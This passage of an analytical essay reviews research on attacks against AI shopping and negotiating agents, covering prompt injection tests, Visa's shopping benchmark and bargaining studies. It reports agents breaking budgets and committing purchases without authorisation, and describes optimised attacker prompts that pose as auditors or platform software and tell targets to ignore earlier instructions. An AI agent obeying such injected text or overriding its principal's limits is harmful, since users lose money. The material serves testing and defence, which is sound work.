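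Platforms can make an attack more expensive by requiring sellers to prove who they are, or cut it short by removing the listing. At $20 a sale, the attacker needs 25 sales to recover the $500, so removing the listing after 20 would leave the attacker with a $100 loss. Anthropic similarly argues that its tests are harsher than real life, because real attackers usually don't know exactly what system they face and each attempt makes them easier to detect. That seems right for an attacker who has to try 200 versions of a page, but it is less reassuring about one who already has a version that works, especially if each victim loses so little that few complain.

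### Do prompt injection tests already cover this?

Existing evaluations cover part of this risk. Some already include payments or attackers that learn, and Wang, Li and colleagues have run injection tests in an online shop. If most thieves work by planting instructions that divert a payment, these tests already target the right attack and mainly need more scenarios involving money.

Even for planted instructions, adaptive evaluation of web agent defences is still limited in scope, according to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses* (November 2026). In the paper's attacks, the agent sees a pop-up with instructions that look harmless and conceal their purpose, and the attacker can revise the pop-up for up to ten rounds against each defence. Such a pop-up is much more like a misleading shop page than a line of hidden text is.

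Researchers could settle this by running both kinds of test on the same agents. If the agents that best resist injections also lose the least money to sellers who adapt, an injection score could stand in for both tests. The objection fails if an agent that almost never follows injected instructions still keeps accepting bad deals. On reasoning alone, the objection is strong for diverted payments but weak for prices and product choice, because a seller can lie about a battery without giving the agent any instruction to resist.

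### Will more capable models resist?

The best supported of the three objections is that newer models resist planted instructions better. In Anthropic's July results, the chance that one of 15 attempts would succeed was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. By September, Gray Swan had added attacks, and Opus 5's figure rose to 4.8%, while Fable 5.1's was 1.0%. The objection succeeds if models push the success rate below the attacker's break-even point, even if some attacks still work.

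More capable models don't always resist attacks better, however. In Anthropic's July browser tests, without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5, the less capable model. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which scan what the model reads and block risky actions, no attack succeeded against either. In September's coding tests, without the scanning, Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 0.3% against Sonnet 5. Part of that difference may arise because Anthropic passes some of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Opus 4.8, but it did not do this in the July tests. Claude 3 Haiku, a small and already old model, was among those that refused the false compliance rule in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*. Training against this kind of attack seems to matter more than general ability.

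Software outside the model can also stop attacks that the model can't. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from models protected in nine different ways. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that worked was ordinary code that checked each reply before the user received it, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. With their default safety settings, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret. These aren't the newest models, and leaking a secret is different from making a bad purchase. Purchases are harder to protect because code can search a reply for a known secret, or compare a payment with a spending limit, but it can't recognise a bad price as easily.

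Attackers get better models as well. A more capable buyer's agent might check the market price before believing the laptop seller, but the seller's agent might also improve and tell a lie that is harder to check. If people also trust better agents with more purchases and larger budgets, *N* and *g* will rise. Ten times as many agents would lower the break-even success rate in the example from 0.025% to 0.0025%.

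The objection would gain a lot of support if each new generation of agents lost less money to counterparties built on equally recent models. It would be wrong if losses stayed level, or fell only for models whose developers had trained them on such attacks. The objection is already strong for planted instructions. It is plausible for persuasion, but resistance to planted instructions is poor evidence that it holds there.

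### Will fraud controls and refunds absorb the losses?

Card payments have dispute procedures, and banks have long experience spotting stolen cards. If the bank or the merchant returns the money, the user may lose little more than time when an agent makes a mistake.

Many of these controls check for transactions the customer did not authorise. In Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk*, Donald Kossmann of Chargebacks911 argues that a manipulated purchase can appear fully authorised and within policy, because the manipulation happened while the agent was deciding. His company sells payment-dispute services, so he has an interest in the problem being serious. The business trip attack supports his argument, at least for blockchain payments, because the transaction had valid signatures and left a normal-looking audit trail. The laptop buyer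 would have an even weaker case over the price, because they personally approved it. The false claim about the battery might be grounds for a dispute if the buyer could prove it.

Refunds would also have to be very common to put the attacker off. If *r* is the share of the takings that the attacker has to return, the attack pays when

*N* × *p* × *g* × (1 − *r*) > *c*

In the original example, the attacker still makes a profit unless *r* is above 95%. Dispute fees and closed accounts would lower that threshold by adding to the attacker's costs. But when a bank refunds a customer from its own funds, the attacker keeps the money and *r* doesn't change. The bank bears the loss instead of the user, which gives it a reason to want better tests.

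Payment companies could test this objection by checking their records for what share of manipulated agent purchases users notice and report, how many are refunded, and who pays for the refunds. They could also make known bad purchases from test accounts and count how many their controls flag. Until someone publishes such figures, the objection is convincing for a card purchase that never arrives, but weak for one that arrives as described and costs too much. It has almost no force for a blockchain payment without escrow.

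## How often do agents buy wrongly or break a budget when nobody attacks them?

An agent can waste its user's money even when nobody attacks it, so measuring the effect of an attack requires knowing how often the agent goes wrong on its own. Suppose an agent buys the wrong television in 23% of tests with honest sellers and in 30% of tests with a seller who tries to mislead it. The dishonest seller then accounts for about seven of the 30 bad purchases in every 100 tests. The best recent figures for shopping without an attacker come from the card company Visa. The most detailed ones for bargaining come from a 2025 experiment on models that developers have since replaced.

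### Visa's shopping benchmark

In November 2026, Visa (2026) released the Visa Agentic Commerce Benchmark, which tests whether a model can find out what a customer needs and then make the right buying decision. Visa tested 22 models from 12 developers on 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a TV, a laptop or a personal care appliance. Each model tried each task three times, for a total of 990 runs.

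The tasks in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) are difficult because the customers, who are also AI agents, volunteer only some of what they know about their needs. In one task, a customer looking for a new TV says that a relative recommended a brand and that they have a membership with a supplier. The model has to ask about their budget, the format of their family videos and their gaming needs.

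To pass a run, the model must uncover every requirement and then buy a suitable product, or buy nothing if there isn't one. A model that guesses the right TV without asking enough questions fails.

The models passed 57.2% of runs. The two best, Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse, passed 82.2% each, and the worst passed 28.9%. Roberts reports that a Claude agent came third with 76% and an OpenAI agent sixth with 64%. Each model had only 45 runs, so Claude was about three runs behind the leaders, and the order at the top could easily change if Visa repeated the test.

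Some failures would cost the customer more than others. In 54% of failed runs, the model still bought something. The share of all runs that ended in a wrong or unjustified purchase was therefore

42.8% × 54% ≈ 23%

or about 229 runs out of 990. The other failures, about 20% of all runs, ended without a purchase, which would mostly waste the customer's time. Some of the passes were also correct decisions not to buy, so the models made at most 795 purchases in total, and at least 29% of those were wrong or unjustified.

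"Unjustified" includes purchases where the model failed to ask about a requirement but happened to choose a product that met it. Those customers would lose nothing, so 23% is an upper limit on the share of runs that ended with the wrong product. It also isn't an estimate for everyday shopping, because Visa chose tasks with hidden requirements, and routine purchases such as reordering printer ink have few of those. People also forget to ask about requirements, but Visa's announcement gives no human pass rate for comparison.

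The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of runs, and the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4%. Much of that gap follows from the pass rule, since a model that misses a requirement fails no matter what it buys, though Visa presents it as a finding about good shopping. The comparison by cost is more informative. The five models most expensive to run passed 67.1% of runs, and the five cheapest passed 50.2%. A company that chose a cheap model for a shopping agent would probably get more bad purchases, though even the expensive models failed about a third of the time.

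#### Do the same tasks keep failing?

All three attempts at a task passed in 34.2% of cases. If every attempt had the same independent 57.2% chance of passing, the figure would be much lower:

0.572³ ≈ 18.7%

The gap means that passes and failures cluster. Some combinations of model and task pass nearly every time, and others nearly always fail.

Differences in overall ability between models explain only part of this. If each model were equally good at all 15 tasks, and the models' scores were as far apart as the published results allow (two at 82.2%, the third at 76%, the sixth at 64% and the worst at 28.9%), all three attempts would pass at most about 24% of the time. The remaining 10 percentage points must come mainly from differences between tasks, either because some are harder for every model or because particular models do worse on certain tasks.

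A pass is some evidence that the model will pass again, but it is still not very reliable. When a model passed one attempt, it also passed the other two about 60% of the time (34.2% ÷ 57.2%). A company that tests each task only once before releasing an agent will therefore miss many of its failures.

#### Buying too readily

An agent that is unsure what the customer needs can ask another question or decline to buy, but in more than half of the failed runs, the models bought something anyway. *Preference Is Not Permission* (October 2026) similarly finds that current models often commit to purchases that people would not want them to make without asking. An agent may correctly predict that its user would like a product and still have no good reason to think the user wants it bought now. The paper argues that the decision should also depend on the price, the urgency and whether the user can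 undo the purchase.

Asking before every purchase would prevent this but would constantly interrupt the user. The paper tests a lighter check, in which the agent asks only when it lacks evidence that the user has authorised the purchase. This reduced unwarranted purchases with far fewer interruptions. People also disagreed about when the agent should ask, and a few examples of one person's own decisions predicted that person's preference better than any choice of prompt or model the researchers tried. The researchers have not yet tested this on real purchase histories or in live shops.

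#### How far to trust Visa's figures

Visa's release in Taiwan has slightly different numbers. 聯合新聞網's *Visa 首創「AI 智慧購物評測」 測試通過率平均僅有五成* reports that the overall pass rate was 56.6%, all three attempts passed 33% of the time, and 53% of failed runs ended in a purchase. The same figures appear in 聯合新聞網's *VISA調查發現僅2成民眾信任AI智慧購物 正確性與穩定性仍不足*, so they are probably not one journalist's error.

Visa doesn't explain the difference in either release, and it is only about six runs out of 990. The best and worst scores are the same in both, and so is the figure for the five models that uncovered the fewest requirements. But the five most expensive models passed 65% of their runs in the Taiwanese version and 67.1% in the American one, and the five that uncovered the most requirements passed 68% and 70.2%, so each gap is about five runs. The most likely explanation is that Visa rescored or reran one or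 two expensive models between the two versions. The change doesn't affect the sums above, since 43.4% × 53% is also about 23%.

Visa has a commercial interest in a high failure rate, because it sells products for agent purchases, called Visa Intelligent Commerce. Its announcement of the benchmark describes them as a response to consumers' lack of trust in AI payments. But OpenAI's agent came only sixth, even though Visa (2026) had announced a partnership with OpenAI in June. The results also contradict Visa's own head of product, Forestell (2026), who had argued two months earlier that the obstacle to agent shopping was not what models can do, and that AI already found products "quite well". Visa has published a white paper and replays of the runs, which should let outsiders check the scoring.

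A more serious limitation is that the test ends when the model decides what to buy. Visa plans to add checkout, payment and order placement but had not tested them by November. The 57.2% figure therefore does not reflect later mistakes, such as choosing the right laptop but ordering two or sending it to an old address. The test does not cover bargaining either.

### Bargaining in *The Automated but Risky Game*

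In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents bargain with each other over real products. The researchers collected 100 electronic devices, vehicles and properties with their actual retail prices, and had GPT-4o estimate what each had cost the seller. Nine models each played buyer and seller against every model, including themselves. Each pair bargained over 50 of the products at five budgets, for up to 30 rounds.

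Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the cost and only the buyer knew the budget. The buyer had instructions to get the lowest price, stay within the budget and reject any offer above it. The seller had instructions to get the highest price and never go below cost, and neither agent had instructions to cheat.

For a product that retails at $1,000 and costs the seller $700, the five budgets would be as follows.

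| Budget level | How the researchers set it | Budget | Prices that respect both sides' limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.2 × retail price | $1,200 | $700 to $1,200 |
| Retail | Retail price | $1,000 | $700 to $1,000 |
| Mid | Halfway between retail price and cost | $850 | $700 to $850 |
| Wholesale | Cost | $700 | $700 only |
| Low | 0.8 × cost | $560 | None |

With a budget of $560, the buyer's agent should walk away. Any deal would break at least one side's limit, and a deal at $600 would break both, because the buyer would overspend by $40 and the seller would lose $100. The low budget is a useful test because many people would judge a negotiating agent by whether it closes the deal, and here a competent agent has to refuse one.

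#### Constraint violations

A constraint violation is a deal that breaks a limit set by the principal. The table gives the share of all negotiations in which the price was over the buyer's budget or below the seller's cost.

| Model | Over budget | Below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
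| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

These averages cover all five budgets, but no buyer exceeded the high or retail ones. If each budget accounted for a fifth of the negotiations, as the design implies, the overspending rate across the other three was about 20% for Qwen2.5-7B, 10% for GPT-3.5 and 5% for o4-mini. The agents would therefore have been less reliable for people with smaller budgets.

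A low rate can come from closing few deals rather than from skill. GPT-4o-mini overspent least, but it also closed fewer deals than average at every budget, so it had fewer chances to overspend. The smallest rates may contain measurement errors. GPT-4o read the messages to determine whether the buyer had accepted and at what price, and if it occasionally misread a polite reply as an acceptance, that would matter for a rate under 1%. The rates also don't measure the size of the breaches, since a deal one dollar over budget counts the same as one that empties the account.

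#### Overpayment, deadlock and early settlement

In this experiment, overpayment means paying more than the retail price. It happened mostly with the high budget. The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini avoided it, but the other four models overpaid in some deals. Zhu and colleagues read a sample of the conversations and found that the seller had often asked early on how much the buyer could spend. Many buyers answered, despite instructions to keep the budget private unless necessary. In the example, a seller who learns that the budget is $1,200 might ask for $1,150, and the buyer's agent might accept because the price is within its limit. The spending limit would not stop the deal, even though the principal would pay $150 more than the listed price.

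In a deadlock, the agents use all 30 rounds without a deal or a clear refusal. Buyers often kept asking for a discount after the seller had stated its lowest price. Weaker models with low budgets did this most, especially Qwen2.5-7B. The principal loses time and pays for running the model. This loss is probably small for one purchase but could add up for a company that sends thousands of enquiries.

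The fourth failure, early settlement, is harder to notice because the deal looks fine. Buyers with larger budgets tended to accept as soon as the price fell within budget, though they were told to get the lowest price possible. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points larger at the most successful budget level than at the least successful, or about $90 on the $1,000 product. Some of that difference may come from the budgets themselves, because a $700 budget only permits deals that are at least 30% off. Comparing the high and retail budgets would be fairer, since neither forces the buyer to get a discount. If the effect is real, a user who sets a generous limit to avoid a failed purchase will pay a higher price.

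#### What a weaker agent costs its user

Some of the loss came from a difference in skill, even when neither agent broke a rule. Zhu and colleagues compared 39 cases in which every pairing they studied reached a deal. When DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself, the average discount was 6.11%, which would make the price of the $1,000 product about $939. The discount fell to 2.99% (about $970) when GPT-3.5 replaced DeepSeek-R1 as the buyer, and rose to 17.35% (about $827) when GPT-3.5 replaced it as the seller. Using the weaker agent would therefore cost the buyer about $31 or the seller about $112.

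Models that negotiate better deals may also make fewer mistakes. Across six models, the researchers found a correlation of −0.67 between bargaining ability and a combined score for the four failures. With only six models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance, and the table above shows exceptions. The strongest negotiator overall, o3, broke its budget about five times as often as DeepSeek-V3.

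These results are now mostly useful as a list of failures to look for. GPT-3.5 and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model are poor guides to how a shopping agent would behave in late 2026, and the researchers deliberately used simple prompts that weren't tuned to prevent mistakes. Newer tests still give agents private limits. In one of the 200 tasks in *Agentic Commerce World* (2026), for example, a buyer's agent might have up to $100 for a grinder that the seller's agent must not sell for less than $90. The agents can only propose actions, and a separate platform checks each one before it takes effect. This lets researchers distinguish an agent that never tries to overspend from one that tries and gets blocked.

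### When is an error a security problem?

An error is a failure that nobody is trying to cause, while an attack is a deliberate attempt to make the agent fail. The same bad purchase can be either one. For example, if an agent buys a TV that can't play the family's videos because it forgot to ask about formats, that is an error, but it is an attack if the seller left the formats out of the listing because agents tend not to ask.

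One could argue that errors belong to ordinary quality control. Every product has defects, and calling each one a security problem would make the term useless. Many errors also benefit nobody. A seller gains nothing from a deadlocked negotiation, and a shop that sells an unsuitable TV may have to take it back.

Leaving errors to quality control is risky because it usually measures how often a product fails in typical use, and an attacker can choose unusual conditions. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 50% of purchases where the seller asks a certain question, and in 1% of all others. If only one seller in 100 asks it, the average error rate is about 1.5%, which seems tolerable. Once sellers learn that the question works, more will ask it, and the error rate will rise towards 50% without any change in the agent.

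In the bargaining experiment, Qwen2.5-7B went below cost as a seller in 7.91% of all negotiations, but in almost 18.5% of those where the buyer had the lowest budget. A buyer with $1,000 in the bank can exploit this by telling his own agent that it has only $560. A seller can exploit a buyer agent's tendency to overpay by asking for its budget. Other habits, such as accepting the first proposal that arrives, may be just as easy to exploit.

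An error is therefore worth treating as a security problem if someone else can cause it and would profit from it. Accepting inflated prices clearly meets that standard, while deadlock mostly doesn't. The failures in Visa's benchmark partly meet it, because a seller can't control what a customer forgets to mention but can write a vague listing and wait for agents that don't ask. This is more worrying because the failures cluster, so a seller who finds a type of purchase that agents reliably get wrong can concentrate on it.

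Testers often can't tell from a conversation whether a seller meant to exploit a weakness, because asking about a budget is normal bargaining. *Profit is the Red Team* avoids guessing at motives by judging attacks by their outcome. To measure an attack's effect this way, testers also have to run the same tasks with an ordinary seller and compare the outcomes.

The number of runs needed to show that an attack caused a failure depends on how often that failure happens without one. An agent that nobody attacks will almost never send money to a particular stranger's account, so even a few such payments in an injection test are good evidence that the attack worked. Bad purchases are common without an attacker, so detecting an increase takes more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in bad purchases from 23% to 30%, a tester would need about 620 runs with an honest seller and another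 620 with a dishonest one, whereas Visa's benchmark has 45 runs per model.

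## How much can a counterparty extract through bargaining?

To measure how much a counterparty takes from an agent, a tester has to know what the deal was worth to both sides. That is rarely possible in a real market, because a buyer doesn't know the lowest price the seller would have accepted. Researchers therefore use games in which they set the values themselves and score each player by its surplus, which is its gain from a deal compared with making no deal. A buyer who would pay up to $80 for something and gets it for $50 has a surplus of $30.

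### Profit-driven red teaming

Red teaming is security testing in which testers play the attacker. They usually decide in advance what counts as a successful attack, such as a leaked password. In *Profit is the Red Team* (March 2026), Wang and colleagues measured an attack's success only by the attacker's profit.

The agent under test, the target, kept the same model and prompt throughout. The attacker, a second agent that always ran on GPT-5.2, began with an ordinary prompt telling it to maximise its own payoff. A search program then wrote variants of the attacker's prompt, played each variant against the target, averaged the profits and kept the best four. It wrote three variants of each of those four, tested them in the same way, and stopped after five rounds, for a total of at most 60 prompts. The program's only feedback on the attacker's messages was how much money they made, and it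 had no list of known attacks.

Wang and colleagues then played 20 games with the attacker's original prompt and 20 with the most profitable one. The target was the same in both sets, so any large difference came from the search. Sixty prompts is a small number, and a dishonest seller who could practise on a copy of a popular shopping agent could probably test many more.

#### The ultimatum game

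Two players have 100 to split and up to ten turns to agree. A deal costs each of them 30, and if they don't agree, both get nothing. Their surpluses from a deal are

attacker's surplus = attacker's share − 30

target's surplus = (100 − attacker's share) − 30

and these always add up to 40. An even split gives each player 20. If the attacker's surplus from a deal is more than 40, the target's is below zero, and the target would have done better to walk away. Economists call this a dominated deal.

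| Target | Attacker's average surplus before the search | After the search | Target's average surplus after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 |

Before the search, every target got close to an even split. Afterwards, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 out of 100 in a deal that cost it 30. The published results show no variation, so it seems to have done this in all 20 games.

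GPT-5.2 appears to have done best, since the attacker averaged slightly less than 40 against it. But GPT-5.2 itself lost 13.10 per game on average. If every game had ended in a deal, the two averages would add up to 40, as they do for the other five targets. They add up to only 26. Games without a deal count as zero for both players, so the share of games that ended in a deal was

(39.10 − 13.10) ÷ 40 = 0.65

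or 13 games out of 20. In those 13 games, the attacker must have earned about 60 on average and GPT-5.2 must have lost about 20, which corresponds to a split of roughly 90 to 10. Wang and colleagues do not publish the number of deals, so this is an inference, but the spread of their results supports it. Thirteen games worth about 60 to the attacker and seven worth nothing would give a 95% confidence interval of about 13.8 on either side of the average, and the published interval has the same width.

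GPT-5.2 refused about a third of the time and otherwise accepted very bad deals. Kimi-K2 let the attacker earn slightly more on average, but its principal lost much less. Someone comparing the two models only on the attacker's profit would choose GPT-5.2, even though it lost more of its principal's money.

#### Trade, auctions and shared projects

The second game is closest to ordinary commerce. A seller rents out an AI chip for a day, which costs the seller 40 and is worth 80 to the buyer. The attacker plays the buyer in the published examples. Its surplus against GPT-OSS-120B rose from 29.10 to 60.26, so it paid about 20 for something that cost the seller 40. Its surplus against GPT-5.2 rose from 17.85 to 36.75, which implies an average price of about 43.

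GPT-5.2 sold at just above its cost on average in this game, so it kept only about 3 of the 40 in value that the deal created. An even split would have given it 20. A rule against selling below cost would have recovered little of that shortfall, because most of the attacker's gain came from prices the rule permits.

In the auction, two bidders compete for an item worth 30 to each of them, and the higher sealed bid wins. The attacker's surplus against GPT-OSS-120B rose from 12.20 to 29.15, so it won while paying less than 1 on average. One tactic was to pose as an official and announce that only very small bids were valid. The target loses no money in this game, but it misses the chance to buy the item for less than it is worth.

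In the last game, two players can fund a shared project that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each of them. Each privately commits a contribution, and if the total falls short, both get their money back. GPT-OSS-120B paid the whole 100 and lost 30 every time, while the attacker paid nothing. Against GPT-5.2, the attacker's surplus rose from 16.50 to 31.30.

The attacker earned more after the search in all 24 combinations of game and target.

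#### How solid the numbers are

The paper mislabels the intervals in its ultimatum table as confidence intervals for the attacker's gain, when they can only be intervals for the attacker's surplus after the search. For GPT-OSS-120B, for example, the gain is 44.50 but the interval runs from 65 to 65. The table for the other three games has the same error. For most targets the error doesn't matter, because the gains are far larger than the spread. But it makes the gain of 18.85 against GPT-5.2 in the ultimatum game look more certain than it is. A corrected interval would run from about 5 to 33, or slightly wider.

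Twenty games also show only how reliably one attack prompt works. A second search against the same target might find a better or worse prompt, and the intervals don't include that uncertainty. The order of the targets could easily change, but chance seems unlikely to explain a rise from 20 to 65.

The targets also had short prompts. Each contained a description of the game, the agent's private value, an instruction to maximise its payoff and a light reminder that it didn't need to reveal private information. A company deploying a negotiating agent would presumably give it more guidance. OpenAI has also released several models since GPT-5.2, and these results don't show how the newer ones would do.

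#### Haggling or fake notices?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the attacker relied mainly on negotiation tactics, such as urgency and plausible constraints, rather than prompt injection. Their examples only partly support this. They sorted the attacker's messages into 21 groups across the four games and published one or two examples from each. In at least 11 of the groups, the attacker poses as an authority or misstates how the game works. It claims to be an auditor, a compliance office or the software running the test, or it says the screen shows the two players' shares the wrong way round. Several of these messages tell the target to ignore its earlier instructions, which is prompt injection by any normal definition.

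Other groups contain ordinary haggling, where the attacker opens with a low offer, asks for the seller's lowest price, or says it has to decide today. One group consists of offers to split the money evenly.

The paper doesn't break down the profit by tactic, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 20.5 to 65 came from haggling. A low opening offer seems unlikely to make an agent accept 5 out of 100. The worst losses probably came from false claims about the rules, and a good defence against prompt injection might prevent many of those losses.

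Messages about scoring and test software may also work better in a test than in a real market. An agent in an artificial game has some reason to believe it is in a benchmark that a stranger might be running. The nearest equivalent in a real marketplace is a fake notice from the platform or the payment company. The agent would find such a notice more plausible, but the platform could label each message with its true sender.

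#### Teaching the target from its losses

Wang and colleagues also tested a simple defence. They collected each target's worst games, had the target's own model summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, and added the rules to its prompt. When they replayed the ultimatum game against the same attacker, every target now made a profit on average, from 1.55 for MiniMax-M2.5 to 9.30 for GPT-5.2.

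This is a large improvement from a few lines of text, but 9.30 is still less than half of what an even split would give. A target might also have earned so little because it walked away from some games, which would be sensible against an opponent that never makes a fair offer.

The rules came from games against one attacker, and the main test used the same attacker. A real counterparty would look for something the rules don't cover. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the improved targets also do well against a newly optimised attacker in most settings, although a minority need more rounds of training. They give no figures for this, so for now the rules are best understood as a patch for known attacks.

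The published uncertainty is too small here as well. The interval for Qwen3-32B's improvement has zero width, even though the model's losses before the change varied from game to game.

### Losses against ordinary counterparties

GPT-5.2 performs very differently against counterparties that haven't been trained to exploit it. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts in 9,840 negotiations. The seller makes goods for 30 each and the buyer resells them for 60, but only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer can lose money by paying more than its expected sales revenue, and the seller by accepting less than its costs.

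In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself. At least one side ended up with a loss in 19.2% of negotiations for the least capable tier of models, 0.6% for the middle tier and 0.0% for the companies' best models, including GPT-5.2. Most of the loss-making deals came from GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%), the only two models in the study that don't reason step by step before answering. In about four out of five loss-making deals, a buyer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue.

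The best models faced models from other companies in 1,440 negotiations. Three ended in a loss, all with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the seller.

The attacker may not account for the whole difference between GPT-5.2's 0.0% and its roughly 13 bad deals out of 20, because Liang and Xu explicitly told their agents to reject any offer that would lose money, and the contracts were different too. The experiment by Wang and colleagues allows a fairer comparison. In it, GPT-5.2 with the same prompt got about half the surplus against an ordinary opponent and took a heavy loss against an optimised one. Together, the two studies suggest that a strong model rarely accepts a losing deal by mistake but that an opponent can push it into one. A low error rate against ordinary counterparties is therefore weak evidence of security.

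#### Who gets the larger share

Even when an agent avoids a loss, its share of the gain depends heavily on its opponent. GPT-5.2 got more than the smaller, weaker GPT-5-mini by holding out longer. It earned $931 on average when selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when selling to GPT-5.2.

A model's general ability doesn't predict how well it bargains against other companies' models. Qwen3-Max is one of the strongest models in the study, yet as a seller it kept only 21% of the surplus against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and about 34% against GPT-5.2. A company that tested its selling agent only against a copy of that agent or a single rival could misjudge how much other buyers would take.

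Patience had the strongest influence on the split. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each would lose from every extra round, and buyers got 71% of the surplus when the seller was in more of a hurry but 40% when the buyer was. Because both agents knew the true figures, the study doesn't show what happens when a counterparty lies about its deadline, as the laptop seller did by inventing a buyer who was coming at five o'clock.

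*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that the best models of the 13 tested nearly always closed a deal when one was possible, but differed in how much of the surplus they captured. The agents bargained with programmed opponents, one of which used hardball tactics and pressure. Because the opponents' programs are fixed, a poor result is clearly due to the agent rather than an unusually good opponent, but the opponents also can't discover tactics that their programmers left out.

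#### An obvious trick that failed

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Its benchmark, AgenticPay, contains 160 negotiation tasks covering online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and flat rentals. The agents bargain over price and over terms such as delivery time, return policy and lease length.

In a small additional test, a scripted buyer offered the full asking price but put an extreme clause in its message, such as a right to refunds for a century or a rent that could never rise. The formal contract had no field for the clause, so only the seller's agent could catch it. Agents running on GPT-5.4 and on Qwen3-VL-32B, a much smaller open model, consistently noticed these clauses and refused. Liu and colleagues call this baseline robustness to obvious contract exploitation.

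The word "obvious" matters here because the buyer followed a script and couldn't try a milder clause after the first refusal. A ten-year refund might get through where a hundred-year one doesn't. Wang and colleagues' attacker also took little with its original prompt. Liu and colleagues say that tests with adaptive attackers and with clauses of varying severity still need to be done.

An agent can get a bad deal without being exploited. In the main AgenticPay results, agents agreed most of the time, but their deals produced on average only 57% to 67% of the greatest possible joint benefit, depending on the model. For example, a tenant who would happily sign for two years and a landlord who badly wants a long lease might settle on one year. Both do worse than they would have with a two-year lease, and neither has gained at the other's expense. A tester who looks only at the tenant's result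 could mistake this for exploitation.

### Project Deal

These experiments all use invented budgets. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with real goods and owners, which the company ran in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices, and each person's agent then had $100 to spend. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel without checking with anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

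Anthropic secretly ran the market four times with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one run counted, an all-Opus one, and the participants didn't know which it was until the end.

Anthropic compared the same items across runs and estimates that an Opus agent sold an item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did, and bought one for $2.45 less. The average price was $20.05, so the differences are about 13% and 12%. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. Anthropic cautions that the estimates may be somewhat too high, because the agents chose their own deals and Opus may have found better opportunities.

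Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. Someone with a weaker agent probably couldn't make up the gap with stricter instructions.

#### Why satisfied users are not a test result

The participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus agents scored 4.05 on average, and deals made by Haiku agents scored 4.06.

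The fairness scores may be less informative than they look. Each end of the scale means the deal was unfair to a different party. If those parties were the buyer and the seller, Haiku agents that sold too cheaply would move the average one way and Haiku agents that paid too much would move it back, so the average could be 4 even if many deals were unfair.

Other survey questions don't have this problem, and their answers also showed little difference. Participants were 0.22 points more satisfied with their Opus deals on a seven-point scale, which could easily be chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, which could also be chance. With so few people, the survey can't rule out that some of them noticed a difference, but the difference was not obvious, even to employees of an AI company who were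 looking at the results of all four runs side by side.

An ordinary user has much less information. The owner of the bike would see an offer of $38, above the minimum he had named, and would have no reason to think that another agent could have got $65. His satisfaction would depend on whether he got rid of the bike, how much trouble it was and whether the buyer was pleasant, and a manipulative buyer can be very pleasant. A company that tested its agent by asking customers if they were satisfied would therefore miss the losses that customers can't see. It could find those losses only by comparing prices for the same goods.

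Project Deal can't show how the agents would do against someone trying to cheat them. The participants were colleagues who would meet in person to hand over the goods, Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and no one trained an agent to exploit the others. The 12% to 13% is closer to an estimate of what a weaker agent costs its user in trades between colleagues.

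### Where does hard bargaining end and attack begin?

Wang and colleagues judge an attack only by its outcome. This makes the test easy to score, but it would also count every good negotiator as an attacker. If a buyer politely talks a seller down from an even split to 45%, the seller is reliably worse off, but the buyer has done nothing wrong.

A counterparty can extract a lot of money through honest tactics. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) found that agents work out early and accurately what the other side wants, but fail to use that knowledge. The opening offers largely determine the final deal, so a counterparty who knows this can gain by opening with an extreme offer, as people have long done in markets.

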